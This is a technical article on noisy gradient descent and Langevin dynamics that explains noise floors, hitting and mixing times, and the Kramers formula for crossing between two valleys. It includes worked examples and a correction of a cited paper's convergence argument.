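# How long noisy gradient descent stays at a local minimum, and when it moves to another

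## Noisy gradient descent, local minima and the two time scales

Gradient descent is a method for minimising a function by repeatedly taking a short step in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Noisy gradient descent adds a random vector to every step. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it widely. It tends to work on two very different time scales, since it usually gets near a local minimum quickly and may then stay there for a very long time before it moves to another. How long each stage takes depends on the shape of the function, the size of the steps and the strength of the noise.

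The loss F(w) is a function of w, a list of d numbers, where d is the dimension. When training a neural network, w holds the network's weights and F(w) is its average error on the training examples. The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of slopes at w. It points uphill, so each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it from w. The current value of w is called the iterate.

### A landscape with two valleys

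When d = 2, we can picture F(w) as the height of the ground at point w on a map. Suppose the ground has two valleys. The western valley's lowest point is at height 1, the eastern valley's is at height 0, and the lowest pass between them is at height 3. Both low points are local minima because every nearby point is higher, and the eastern one is also the global minimum. The pass is a saddle point, where the ground is level but falls towards both valleys and rises along the ridge on either side.

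The basin of a minimum is the set of points from which noiseless gradient descent converges to it. Here, each basin is everything on one side of the ridge. The barrier is the height from the minimum to the lowest pass out of its basin, which is 2 from the west and 3 from the east. Without noise, gradient descent that starts in the western basin never leaves it.

The picture comes from physics, where energy takes the place of loss. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review how far it applies to neural networks. In networks with far more weights than they need to fit the data, the global minima typically form connected sets, and paths of low loss join solutions from separate training runs. The loss of a large network may therefore look quite different from the simplest case of two isolated valleys.

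### Noise on purpose

The general form of the noisy method is the Langevin update:

w(t+1) = w(t) − a(t)·∇F(w(t)) + b(t)·ξ(t)

Here t is the step number, a(t) is the step size, b(t) is the noise size, and ξ(t) is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn anew at each step.

One reason to add noise is to escape poor local minima. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, plot the error rate of a simple classifier on 5,000 examples next to its error rate with unlimited data. The two curves nearly coincide, but the curve for 5,000 examples has many additional small dips, some of which are poor places to stop. Without noise, gradient descent stops in the first dip it reaches, but noise can carry the iterate out of it.

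The other reason is sampling. A Bayesian statistician wants many values of w drawn from the posterior, the distribution that weights each value by how plausible it is given the data and some prior belief. With noise of the right size, the iterates become draws from the posterior.

*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced SGLD, a method for sampling from the posterior. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over the whole dataset at every step, so SGLD estimates it from a small random batch, called a minibatch. With a step parameter ε, each update moves w by ε/2 times the estimated gradient of the log posterior and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to each coordinate.

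The iterate therefore receives injected noise with variance ε and minibatch noise with variance (ε/2)²V, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate. If V is 1,000, then at ε = 0.01 the minibatch noise has variance 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the injected noise. At ε = 0.0001 the variances are 0.0000025 and 0.0001. As the steps shrink, SGLD thus changes from something close to ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has only minibatch noise, into a sampler. This change does not imply that the iterate moves from one valley to another.

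Welling and Teh tried the method on a posterior with two peaks, built from 100 data points and two parameters. They made 10,000 passes through the data, using one data point per update, for a million updates in total, and decreased ε from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples reproduced the posterior accurately. This was an easy test, though, with only two parameters and many updates for such a small problem.

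### Temperature, elapsed time and the Gibbs distribution

Temperature and elapsed time make different versions of the update comparable. The temperature is T = b²/(2a), though papers often use 1/T instead. The elapsed time is the sum of the step sizes so far.

The temperature contains the square of the noise size because the variances of independent noise terms add. Over n steps in a region where the gradient hardly changes, the gradient terms add up to n·a times the gradient, and the noise terms have a total variance of n·b². If the step size is halved and the number of steps doubled, the gradient's contribution stays the same, but the total variance of the noise stays the same only if b² is halved too. The noise must therefore shrink like the square root of the step size. If it is proportional to the step size instead, its effect vanishes as the steps get smaller. Chen, Du and Tong (2019),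 in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use this difference in scaling to distinguish SGLD from ordinary SGD.

With b = √(2aT), the update imitates a process in continuous time:

w(t+1) − w(t) = −a·∇F(w(t)) + √(2T)·√a·ξ(t)

dw = −∇F(w) ds + √(2T) dB(s)

In the second line, s is elapsed time and B is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a time a is Gaussian with variance a, as is √a·ξ(t). The process in the second line is called the Langevin diffusion. At a fixed temperature T, its long-run distribution is the Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to exp(−F(w)/T).

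In one dimension, the exponential comes from a balance between two flows of probability. Let p(w) be the density of the iterate. The gradient moves probability downhill at a rate F′(w)·p(w), and the noise spreads it from higher to lower density at a rate T·p′(w). The two flows cancel when T·p′(w) = −F′(w)·p(w), and the solution is a multiple of exp(−F(w)/T).

The result needs conditions on F. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, assume that the gradient changes smoothly and that, far from the origin, the downhill direction points inwards strongly enough to keep the iterate from drifting to infinity. A fixed step size leaves a small error because the update only approximates the diffusion. In Welling and Teh's version, a = ε/2 and b² = ε, so T = 1. If F is minus the log posterior, the Gibbs distribution is then the posterior.

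Notation varies between papers. The survey *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) writes the density with T, as here. Zhang, Liang and Charikar call the inverse temperature the "temperature", so a high value in their paper means little noise.

Elapsed time can be much smaller than the number of steps. Welling and Teh's million updates add up to roughly 110 units of time. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (Zhao, 2018) uses the schedule a = 1/t and b = 1/√t to explain a fast and a slow phase of training. Under this schedule, T stays at 1/2 and a million steps add up to about 14 units.

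### Why a low temperature favours the global minimum, eventually

If the two valleys have the same shape and differ only in height, the Gibbs distribution makes the eastern valley exp(1/T) times as likely as the western one. This factor is 2.7 at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 0.1. As T falls towards zero, nearly all the probability gathers near the global minimum, so a single draw at low temperature is very probably a near-optimal w.

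When the dimension d is high, the temperature T must be very low to keep the average loss near its minimum. Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan (2024), in *Langevin Dynamics*, illustrate this with the loss F(w) = ‖w‖², which has a single minimum. Under the Gibbs distribution each coordinate has variance T/2, so the average loss is dT/2. With a million coordinates, an average loss of 0.01 requires T = 0.00000002. In general, a loss within ε of the minimum requires a temperature of order ε/d.

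The Gibbs distribution depends on the depth and width of the valleys. It does not give the waiting time, which also depends on the height of the pass between them. Suppose the pass rises from height 3 to height 6 and the valleys stay the same. At T = 0.1 the Gibbs distribution hardly changes, because the region around the pass already had almost no probability. But the time to cross grows roughly like the exponential of the barrier divided by T, so it becomes about ten trillion times longer.

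*Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (Naldi, Rando and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of steps needed to reach an average loss within ε of the minimum. Up to logarithms, the bound is d·C²/(T²ε²), where C is the log-Sobolev constant, which measures how slowly the diffusion approaches the Gibbs distribution. C can make the bound very large, because on a loss with several valleys it may be exponential in both the inverse temperature and the dimension. Lowering the temperature T therefore improves the final answer but can greatly increase the number of steps needed to reach it. Earlier bounds contained C³, and Naldi and colleagues point out that going from C³ to C² removes an exponential factor.

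### Rates, and what "exponential" refers to

An error that shrinks by a constant factor per step falls at a linear rate, so called because the logarithm of the error plotted against the number of steps is a straight line. An error of order 1/t after t steps falls more slowly, at a sublinear rate. If the error starts at 1 and halves at every step, it is below one thousandth after 10 steps and below one millionth after 20. An error of 1/t is still one tenth after 10 steps and takes a million steps to reach one millionth.

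With noise of fixed strength, the loss falls at a linear rate only down to a floor. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, proved a bound of this form on the expected loss of wide neural networks under the Langevin diffusion with a penalty on large weights. The linear rate does not depend on the temperature. The proof does not use the constant C, so the loss can fall fast long before the iterate's distribution is close to the Gibbs distribution. The width the bound requires grows with the number of training examples and with the inverse temperature.

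Papers on continuous time call the same linear rate "exponential convergence", because the error follows exp(−λs) for some λ, which may be tiny. Raginsky and colleagues prove that the diffusion approaches the Gibbs distribution exponentially fast in this sense. They also observe that with several local minima, 1/λ unavoidably grows exponentially in the inverse temperature, so a process that converges exponentially can still take exponentially long to get close to the Gibbs distribution.

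A run is polynomial in some quantity n if its length grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and exponential if it grows like a constant raised to a multiple of n. At n = 100, the cube of n is a million, while eⁿ has 44 digits. Both terms are meaningful only once n is specified. With the landscape and the temperature fixed, the average time to leave a valley is a single number, so "exponential" can only describe how that number changes with the dimension, the inverse temperature or the barrier. For a smoothed version of the loss, Raginsky and colleagues give a bound on 1/λ that does not depend on the dimension but is exponential in the inverse temperature. If the accuracy target requires lowering T to ε/d, an exponential in 1/T becomes an exponential in d, even though the barrier has not changed.

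### Hitting, escape and mixing

The hitting time of a set is the time until the iterate first enters it. Chen, Du and Tong give a brief argument that this time is short for the set of points where the gradient is small. Suppose the loss is never negative and its curvature never exceeds K in any direction. While the gradient's norm is above ε, the expected loss of the diffusion falls by at least ε² − TKd per unit of time. The expected time to reach a point with gradient norm below ε is therefore at most the starting loss divided by ε² − TKd, provided T is small enough to keep this denominator positive. The bound contains no exponential factor, but the argument does not distinguish minima from saddle points, where the gradient is also zero.

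The escape time is the time until the iterate leaves a basin. The mixing time is the time until the distribution of the iterate is close to its long-run law from any starting point. If an iterate starts on the eastern floor, its hitting time for the global minimum is zero. The mixing time on the same landscape is long because it also accounts for iterates that start in the west and have to cross to the east.

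Bounds on hitting times can be far smaller than bounds on mixing times. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a version of SGLD hits an approximate local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and the other parameters, even where mixing takes exponentially long. Their algorithm returns the best point it has visited, so the guarantee does not cover where the iterates go afterwards. Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan bound the hitting time of near-global minima without proving mixing, but their bound contains a constant that can be very large when high barriers separate the valleys.

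Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, cover both the short and the long time scale in one theorem. If the algorithm starts at distance r from a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction, then with high probability one of two things happens within an elapsed time proportional to log(r/ε). Either the iterate strays from the path towards this minimum, or it comes within about ε of it and remains there until a much later time, which can be exponential in d. The steps must be small and the temperature low, but the required inverse temperature grows only with the logarithm of the guaranteed stay.

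For any loss, step size and noise, we want to know where the iterate is after polynomially many steps and where it is after exponentially many. Both answers depend on which quantity is growing.

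## Shrinking steps near a single minimum

The simplest loss to analyse is a single bowl with its minimum at w*. Zhao studies an iterate in such a bowl with step size a(t) = 1/t and noise size b(t) = 1/√t. In the proof of Claim 2.1, Zhao tracks the squared distance between the iterate and w* and concludes that the iterate converges to w* quickly. The method dates from the 1950s and is sound, but Zhao omits the damping of old noise when summing the noise terms. With the damping restored, the iterate gets within a certain distance of w* but no closer.

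### The assumptions

Zhao assumes that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction. The proof uses this in the form ⟨w − w*, ∇F(w)⟩ ≥ m‖w − w*‖², where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The negative gradient therefore always has a component towards w*, of size at least m‖w − w*‖. Zhao also assumes that the norm of the gradient is at most M‖w − w*‖, which limits how far a step can overshoot. The last assumption is that every other minimum or saddle point lies further away than a distance of order t, so w* stays the nearest one throughout the run.

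The paper states the curvature assumption around saddle points as well as minima. The assumption cannot hold around a saddle point, because the loss falls in some directions from it. A smooth loss with two minima has a saddle point between them, so taken literally, the assumptions allow only one minimum. They can still hold in a region around w*, and the proof then applies while the iterate stays in that region.

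### Expanding the squared distance

Write w for w(t), and let D(t) be the expected value of ‖w(t) − w*‖². Since the noise is symmetric, its sign does not matter. Inserting the Langevin update and multiplying out gives

‖w(t+1) − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2a⟨w − w*, ∇F(w)⟩ + a²‖∇F(w)‖² + 2b⟨w − w* − a∇F(w), ξ⟩ + b²‖ξ‖²

The curvature assumption bounds the second term on the right by −2ma‖w − w*‖², and the gradient assumption bounds the third by M²a²‖w − w*‖². The fourth term averages to zero because ξ has mean zero and does not depend on w. In the last term, ‖ξ‖² is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians, so its average is d. Together these give

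D(t+1) ≤ (1 − 2m·a + M²·a²)·D(t) + d·b²

Zhao has b² where d·b² belongs. For a network with a million weights, this makes the noise term a million times too small.

With a = 1/t and b² = 1/t, each step multiplies D by 1 − 2m/t + M²/t² and adds d/t. After t steps, the starting distance carries the factors of all t steps. The noise from step s should carry the factors of all the steps after s, since the later gradient steps pull the iterate back towards w* and so shrink old noise too. Zhao drops these factors and adds up the noise terms at full size. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t is about log t, the result is

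D(t+1) = O(1/t)·D(1) + O(log t)

Zhao concludes from this that the iterate converges to a local minimum "linearly fast". But the bound cannot show convergence, because it grows with log t, which increases without limit.

### How fast the iterate forgets its start

The part of the bound that depends on the starting distance is nearly right. For large s, the logarithm of 1 − 2m/s + M²/s² is close to −2m/s, so the logarithm of the whole product is close to −2m·log t, and the product shrinks like t^(−2m). Zhao's O(1/t) is correct if 2m is at least 1, but too optimistic for a flatter bowl, where 2m is less than 1.

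This rate is linear in elapsed time, because the elapsed time after t steps is about log t and t^(−2m) equals exp(−2m·log t). It is sublinear in the number of steps. With m = 1, each tenfold reduction of the squared distance takes about 3.2 times as many steps as the previous one.

Reducing the starting contribution from 10,000 to 1 requires t to grow by a factor of 10,000^(1/(2m)), which is 100 for curvature m = 1 and 10⁴⁰ for m = 0.05. The number of steps is thus polynomial in the starting distance but exponential in 1/m, even though the landscape has no barriers. Bach and Moulines, in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning*, found the same problem for stochastic gradient descent with steps C/n. If C is too small for the curvature, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For convex losses without a positive lower bound on the curvature, their bound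 on the excess loss falls only like 1/log n.

In a steep bowl, by contrast, the early steps can be too long. With step size 1/t and no noise, gradient descent on F(w) = (M/2)‖w‖² multiplies w by 1 − M/t at step t. If M = 100, the first step multiplies the distance from w* by 99, the second by 49, and the iterate keeps moving away until about step 50. By then the distance has grown by a factor of about 5·10²⁸. On a loss with other minima, the iterate would have left its starting basin well before that. Bach and Moulines call the corresponding term in their bound "potentially catastrophic". For step size C/n, the term is exp(2L²C²), where L corresponds to M. One remedy is to start counting at t = M instead of t = 1, so that the step size never exceeds 1/M.

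### The noise floor

If the noise remains damped, then once t is large enough for M²/t² to be negligible, each step removes about (2m/t)·D from the expected squared distance D and adds d/t. The two amounts are equal when D = d/(2m), which is the noise floor of Zhao's schedule. Both amounts are proportional to 1/t, so the floor doesn't change as the steps shrink.

A general lemma turns this balance into a proof. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Version of Chung's Lemma and its Applications*, study errors that each step multiplies by 1 − p and then increases by q, where p and q may change from step to step. Under mild conditions, the error is at most a multiple of the ratio q/p plus a remainder of the starting error. In Zhao's recursion the ratio is constant and the multiple is 1. If the count starts at a large enough t₀ and c stands for 2m − M²/t₀, then

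D(t+1) ≤ d/c + (t₀/(t+1))^c · (D(t₀) − d/c)

whenever the start lies above the floor. The later the count starts, the closer d/c is to d/(2m). The original lemma, which Kai Lai Chung published in 1954, covers noise that shrinks by some power of t faster than the damping does, and it shows that the error then tends to zero. In Zhao's schedule the noise and the damping shrink equally fast, which is the borderline case that Chung's lemma excludes.

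The floor can also be read off the temperature, which this schedule keeps at 1/2. The steps get shorter, but the noise never gets weaker relative to the gradient. Durmus and Moulines (2016), in *High-dimensional Bayesian inference via the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, give the matching bound for the Langevin diffusion at temperature 1, where the expected squared distance after elapsed time s is at most

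D(0)·exp(−2ms) + (d/m)·(1 − exp(−2ms))

At temperature T the floor becomes Td/m, which is d/(2m) for T = 1/2. They also prove that, in a bowl of this kind, the distribution of the iterate converges to the Gibbs distribution if the steps shrink to zero and their sum is infinite. Zhao's schedule meets both conditions, so in the long run it produces samples from the Gibbs distribution at temperature 1/2, just as Welling and Teh's schedule produces samples from a posterior.

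This correction affects Zhao's wider argument about polynomially and exponentially long runs. Without damping, the noise term is 3·log n after n³ steps and n after eⁿ steps. Zhao treats the first as negligible and argues that the second may carry the iterate to another minimum. With damping, the term is at most about d/(2m) in both cases, so the recursion gives no reason to expect a change of behaviour after exponentially many steps.

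The recursion also does not rule out a move to another minimum, because it only describes an average within the bowl. Given enough time, an individual run at fixed temperature will make excursions of any size. On a loss with several minima, the time it takes for such an excursion to carry the iterate out of its basin depends on the barrier, which the recursion does not include.

### A worked example

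Let F(w) = ½‖w‖² with d = 100, so that m = M = 1 and w* = 0. At t = 1 the step size is 1, and a single step would erase the starting point completely. To see the decay, start the count at t = 10 with a squared distance of 10,000. Step t multiplies w by (t − 1)/t and adds noise of variance 1/t to each coordinate, so

t²·D(t+1) = (t − 1)²·D(t) + 100·t

The left side at one step supplies the first term on the right at the next, so the terms add up neatly. After step n the expected squared distance is exactly

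10,000·(9/n)² + 100·(10 + 11 + … + n)/n²

At n = 900 the first term is 1 and the second is about 50, for a total of 51. Adding up the noise without damping gives 1 + 100·(1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/900), or about 456. At n = 900,000 the exact value is 50.0 and the undamped bound is 1,146.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. In the long run each coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1/2, and with 100 coordinates the squared distance lies between about 31 and 75 in 99.8% of draws, so the iterate is hardly ever close to w*. Its average loss is 25, compared with 0 at the minimum, and further steps on this schedule will not reduce it.

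In this example the curvature is the same in every direction. If a quadratic bowl has different curvatures h in different directions, each direction contributes 1/(2h) to the floor. A few very flat directions can then account for most of the distance, and d/(2m) is only an upper bound.

### Constant steps

Suppose instead that the step size a and the temperature T are both fixed, so that b² = 2aT. The factor 1 − 2ma + M²a² is now the same at every step, and it is below 1 if a is less than 2m/M². Jiang and colleagues use this kind of recursion as the simplest illustration of their lemma. The starting error shrinks at a true linear rate in steps, and the noise adds up to a floor of

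2Td/(2m − M²a)

which is close to Td/m for small a.

In the example with a = 0.1 and T = 1/2, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.81 and adds 10. The starting point's contribution falls from 10,000 to below 1 in 44 steps, compared with 891 under the 1/t schedule. The difference is far greater in a flat bowl with m = 0.05 and M = 1. Constant steps of a = 0.05 reduce the contribution from 10,000 to 1 in about 3,700 steps, whereas with steps of 1/t, t must grow by the factor of 10⁴⁰ found above.

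The constant step causes a small permanent discretisation error, which raises the floor in the example from 50 to 52.6. Durmus and Moulines calculate the effect for a standard Gaussian target, where a step size a multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − a/2).

This hardly matters for getting near w*, but in sampling it can determine how much computation the whole run needs. Statisticians call the Langevin update with a Gibbs target the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. They often measure its error in Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance between the algorithm's draws and draws from the target when the two are paired as closely as possible. *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models* (2026) gives the standard bound, which is the sum of an exponentially decaying term and a bias due to the step size. To keep the bias below a fixed level, the step must shrink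 like 1/√d.

The example shows where the √d comes from. The standard deviation of each coordinate is 0.725 when it should be 0.707, an error of 0.018. Over 100 coordinates this gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.18, and over 10,000 coordinates it gives 1.8. Bringing the distance back to 0.18 then takes steps about ten times shorter, and about ten times as many of them. *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm* (2026) proves that on the order of (M/m)·√d/ε steps are enough to reach precision ε in any bowl with these curvature bounds. The number of steps needed to sample from a single bowl is therefore polynomial in d, 1/ε and M/m. The best earlier bounds were larger by a factor of √d/ε.

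### Noise with a finite total

The iterate converges to w* itself only if the noise fades relative to the gradient. This happens under the schedule a = b = 1/t, where the temperature is 1/(2t) and the noise in each step adds only d/t² to the squared distance. In the example, the noise from t = 10 onwards adds up to about 10.5 even without damping, whereas the undamped sum under Zhao's schedule is infinite.

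Schedules of this kind are the oldest in the field. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) gives a way to find, from noisy trials, the level x at which an experiment's average response equals a given target. One application was bioassay, in which each trial shows only whether a subject responded at the chosen level. After trial n, the method moves x by aₙ times the gap between the target and the observed response. This also multiplies the noise in the response by aₙ, so the noise size is proportional to the step size, not to its square root.

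Robbins and Monro expanded the squared error much as Zhao does and imposed two conditions on the steps. The sum of the steps must be infinite, or the iterate might stop short of the solution. The sum of the squared steps must be finite, which keeps the total noise finite. The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the first condition, and aₙ = 1/n satisfies both this form and the second condition. They then showed that the expected squared error tends to zero if the responses are bounded. They did not know whether the result held for unbounded noise of finite variance, such as Gaussian noise.

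A 1971 theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund covers that case and also gives convergence with probability one. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) formalises a special case that fits the present recursion. Suppose each step multiplies the expected error by at most 1 − p and adds at most a constant times p², where the numbers p satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. Then the error tends to zero with probability one. For a = b = 1/t, we can take p slightly below 2m/t. A single run therefore converges to w* with probability one, however small the positive curvature m is.

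The theorem does not apply to Zhao's schedule. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) explains that the error terms must have a finite sum, and the sum of 1/t is infinite. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this requirement as the main limit on the theorem's use and proves weaker results in which the process converges only to a bounded set.

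The curvature affects how fast the error shrinks. If 2m exceeds 1, the lemma of Jiang and colleagues gives an error of about d/((2m − 1)·n) after n steps, plus a starting contribution that shrinks like n^(−2m), so the total error is O(1/n). If 2m is below 1, the whole error shrinks only like n^(−2m). The table compares the schedules on the worked example, where 2m = 2 and all schedules start from a squared distance of 10,000 at t = 10.

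| After step n | a = 0.1, T = 1/2 | a = 1/t, b = 1/√t | The same, noise undamped | a = b = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 172 | 947 | 1,017 | 902 |
| 90 | 52.6 | 150 | 325 | 101 |
| 900 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 456 | 1.11 |
| 9,000 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 685 | 0.021 |
| 900,000 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 1,146 | 0.00011 |

At n = 900, most of the 1.11 in the last column is still left over from the start. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) recommends using a constant step until the error is near its floor and only then shrinking it. In the example, sixty steps with a = b = 0.1 bring the squared distance from 10,000 down to 5.3. Steps of 1/t from t = 10 to t = 900 then reduce it to 0.11, a tenth of the value in the table. The same paper warns that shrinking steps need a large enough multiplier to reach the O(1/n) rate, and the right multiplier depends on the curvature, which is seldom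 known in advance. Bach and Moulines prefer steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n, combined with averaging the iterates. This gives the O(1/n) rate in a curved bowl without a well-chosen multiplier.

Jiang and colleagues also cover the case where equally good minima form a continuous set rather than a single point. They assume only that the squared norm of the gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss for some μ > 0, which is called the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. With suitable shrinking steps, the expected excess loss of SGD is still O(1/n).

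When there are several separate minima, the Robbins-Monro conditions still make the iterate settle, though not necessarily at a good minimum. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the classical results. With such steps, SGD converges with probability one under various regularity conditions and, apart from degenerate cases, only to local minima. With constant steps it keeps moving and spends most of its time near points where the gradient is zero. The schedule a = b = 1/t thus leaves the iterate near one minimum after polynomially many steps and, typically, even nearer to the same minimum after exponentially many. Slower cooling would give it more time to cross barriers.

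A short enough run with a constant step can also end near the minimum of the basin it started in. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) studies one-dimensional SGD with a = b = ε and noise of finite variance. As ε tends to zero, the iterate after n steps converges in probability to the minimum of its starting basin if nε tends to infinity and nε² tends to zero. The first condition gives the iterate enough time, measured by nε, to reach the minimum, and the second keeps the total noise, measured by nε², small. These conditions correspond to Robbins and Monro's two conditions on shrinking steps. For ε = 0.001, they suggest a run of well over 1,000 and well under 1,000,000 steps.

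## Two valleys and the time to cross between them

A simple loss with two valleys is F(x) = h(x² − 1)², where x is a single weight. Its minima are at x = −1 and x = 1, both at height 0, and the pass between them is at x = 0, at height h, so the barrier is h from either side. As in a single bowl, the iterate soon settles at a noise floor around one of the minima. At a fixed temperature T, however, the noise eventually carries it over the pass, and the average time this takes grows like exp(h/T).

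### Where the bowl argument stops

The recursion for the squared distance assumes that the gradient pulls the iterate towards w* with a strength of at least m times the distance. On the two-valley loss with w* = 1, the pull per unit of distance is 4hx(x + 1). This is 8h at the minimum, 3h at x = 0.5 and 0 at the pass. Between the pass and the western minimum it is negative, so the gradient pushes the iterate away from w*. With m = 3h, the recursion holds for steps that start at x = 0.5 or further east, but fails for steps that start between x = 0.5 and a point beyond the western minimum. The expected squared distance averages over all runs, including those that have strayed into this region, where the damping factor is wrong.

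The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition allows a connected set of minima, but it fails here too, because it requires the loss to be minimal wherever the gradient is zero. As *Free energy Wasserstein gradient flow and their particle counterparts* (2025) explains, the lowest path between two isolated global minima passes through a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal.

Large excursions are rare when the temperature is low. For h = 1 and T = 0.1, the iterate's position in the eastern valley is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.11, so x = 0.5 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the minimum. The pass at x = 0 is easier to reach than this Gaussian implies, because the parabola fitted at the bottom of the valley has height 4 there, while the true height is 1. The Gibbs density at the pass is therefore exp(−10) times its value at the minimum, whereas the Gaussian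 gives exp(−40).

The proof by Tzen and colleagues divides the run into stretches of elapsed time 1/(2M), where M bounds the curvature. Once the iterate has had time to settle, the chance that it strays by more than about ε in any one stretch is at most 2^d·exp(−3ε²/(128T)), where T is the temperature. The chance that it does so at some point in the run is at most the sum of these bounds over all stretches. At a fixed low temperature, the sum exceeds 1 after exponentially many stretches, and the theorem then no longer limits the chance of straying.

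That does not prove that the iterate leaves, because a growing upper bound only means that a jump is no longer ruled out. The same recursion gives the same log t term for F(w) = ½‖w‖², which has no other minimum to jump to. Zhao first writes that the iterate "may jump" during an exponentially long run, but then concludes that it does move to a better optimum.

To prove that a jump happens, we need a lower bound on the chance of leaving. If a run has at least a chance p of leaving during each stretch, wherever in the valley it starts that stretch, the probability that it is still in the valley after k stretches is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. If the chance is exactly one in a million per stretch, 0.1% of runs have left after a thousand stretches, 63% after a million and 99.3% after five million.

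General bounds on the exit time can be far apart. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, describe an early "drift regime", in which the weights gather near a local minimum, and a later "diffusion regime", in which they escape. They bound the mean time to leave a ball of radius R around the minimum. For injected noise and a start at the centre, their lower bound is R²/(2Td), which is the exit time on flat ground. Their upper bound is exponential in 1/T. We need to know the shape of the valley and the pass to tell which bound is closer to the true exit time.

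### The Kramers formula

In one dimension we can calculate the mean crossing time exactly. Let u(x) be the mean elapsed time until an iterate that starts at x reaches the eastern minimum. During a short time δ the iterate moves by −F′(x)·δ on average, with variance 2Tδ. The mean time from x is δ plus the mean time from wherever the iterate is then, so

T·u″(x) − F′(x)·u′(x) = −1

Multiplying by exp(−F(x)/T) turns the left side into a single derivative. Integrating twice, with u(1) = 0, gives

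u(−1) = (1/T) ∫ exp(F(z)/T) · [ ∫ exp(−F(y)/T) dy ] dz

where z runs from −1 to 1 and y runs from −∞ to z. At low temperature, nearly all of the inner integral comes from y near the western minimum, and nearly all of the outer one from z near the pass. Replacing F by a parabola at each of these points turns both integrals into Gaussian ones. Their product is the Kramers formula for the mean crossing time τ:

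τ ≈ 2π / √(F″(−1)·|F″(0)|) · exp((F(0) − F(−1))/T)

*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the formula's history and proofs. Chemists knew the exponential factor from reaction rates, where Van 't Hoff proposed it and Arrhenius gave a physical justification. Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 added the factor that multiplies the exponential.

The barrier and the temperature appear only in the exponential. Raising the barrier by 2.3T makes the crossing ten times slower, and halving the temperature squares the exponential factor. Curvature matters much less. With the same barrier, making the valley four times as curved at its minimum only halves the crossing time.

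For F = h(x² − 1)² the curvature is 8h at the minima and −4h at the pass, so τ is about (1.11/h)·exp(h/T). With h = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Temperature T | Mean elapsed time | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 165 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.05 | 540 million | 54 billion |

The formula becomes exact as T tends to zero. At T = 0.2, the double integral gives 182 units of time, about 11% more than the formula. The formula describes the continuous diffusion rather than the discrete update, but the difference is small here because the step size times the curvature at the minimum is only 0.08. For SGD with larger steps, *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) predicts faster escape from sharp minima than continuous-time theory does.

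The crossing time varies widely between runs. At low temperature it follows an exponential distribution, so the probability that the iterate has not crossed by time s is about exp(−s/τ). Berglund credits Martin Day with the proof of this for the time to leave a region around a minimum, published in 1983. In the example at T = 0.1, about 4% of runs cross within 100,000 steps and about 98% within 10 million. Because the distribution is exponential, an iterate that has spent a million steps in a valley has the same expected time left there as one that has just settled.

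With a constant step size, the barrier also determines how long a run must be for the iterate to cross between valleys. Suppose the run has exp(c/T) steps for some constant c, and T tends to zero. If c is less than h, the iterate almost certainly stays in its first valley. If c is greater than h, it crosses back and forth many times and is equally likely to end in either valley.

### The cheapest path uphill

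Around 1970, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell derived the exponent by comparing paths. For the diffusion to follow a path φ(s), the noise must supply the difference between the path's velocity φ′ and the downhill velocity −∇F. They define the cost of the path as

I = ½ ∫ ‖φ′ + ∇F‖² ds

At low temperature, the probability of staying close to the path is roughly exp(−I/(2T)). Following the gradient downhill costs nothing. For a path that climbs, expanding the square gives

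I = ½ ∫ ‖φ′ − ∇F‖² ds + 2·(F(end) − F(start))

The integral is zero if the path follows a gradient-descent path in reverse. The most likely path from the minimum to the pass therefore has an action of twice the barrier, and its probability is about exp(−barrier/T). Each stretch of time is an attempt with roughly this chance of success, so crossing takes about exp(barrier/T) attempts on average.

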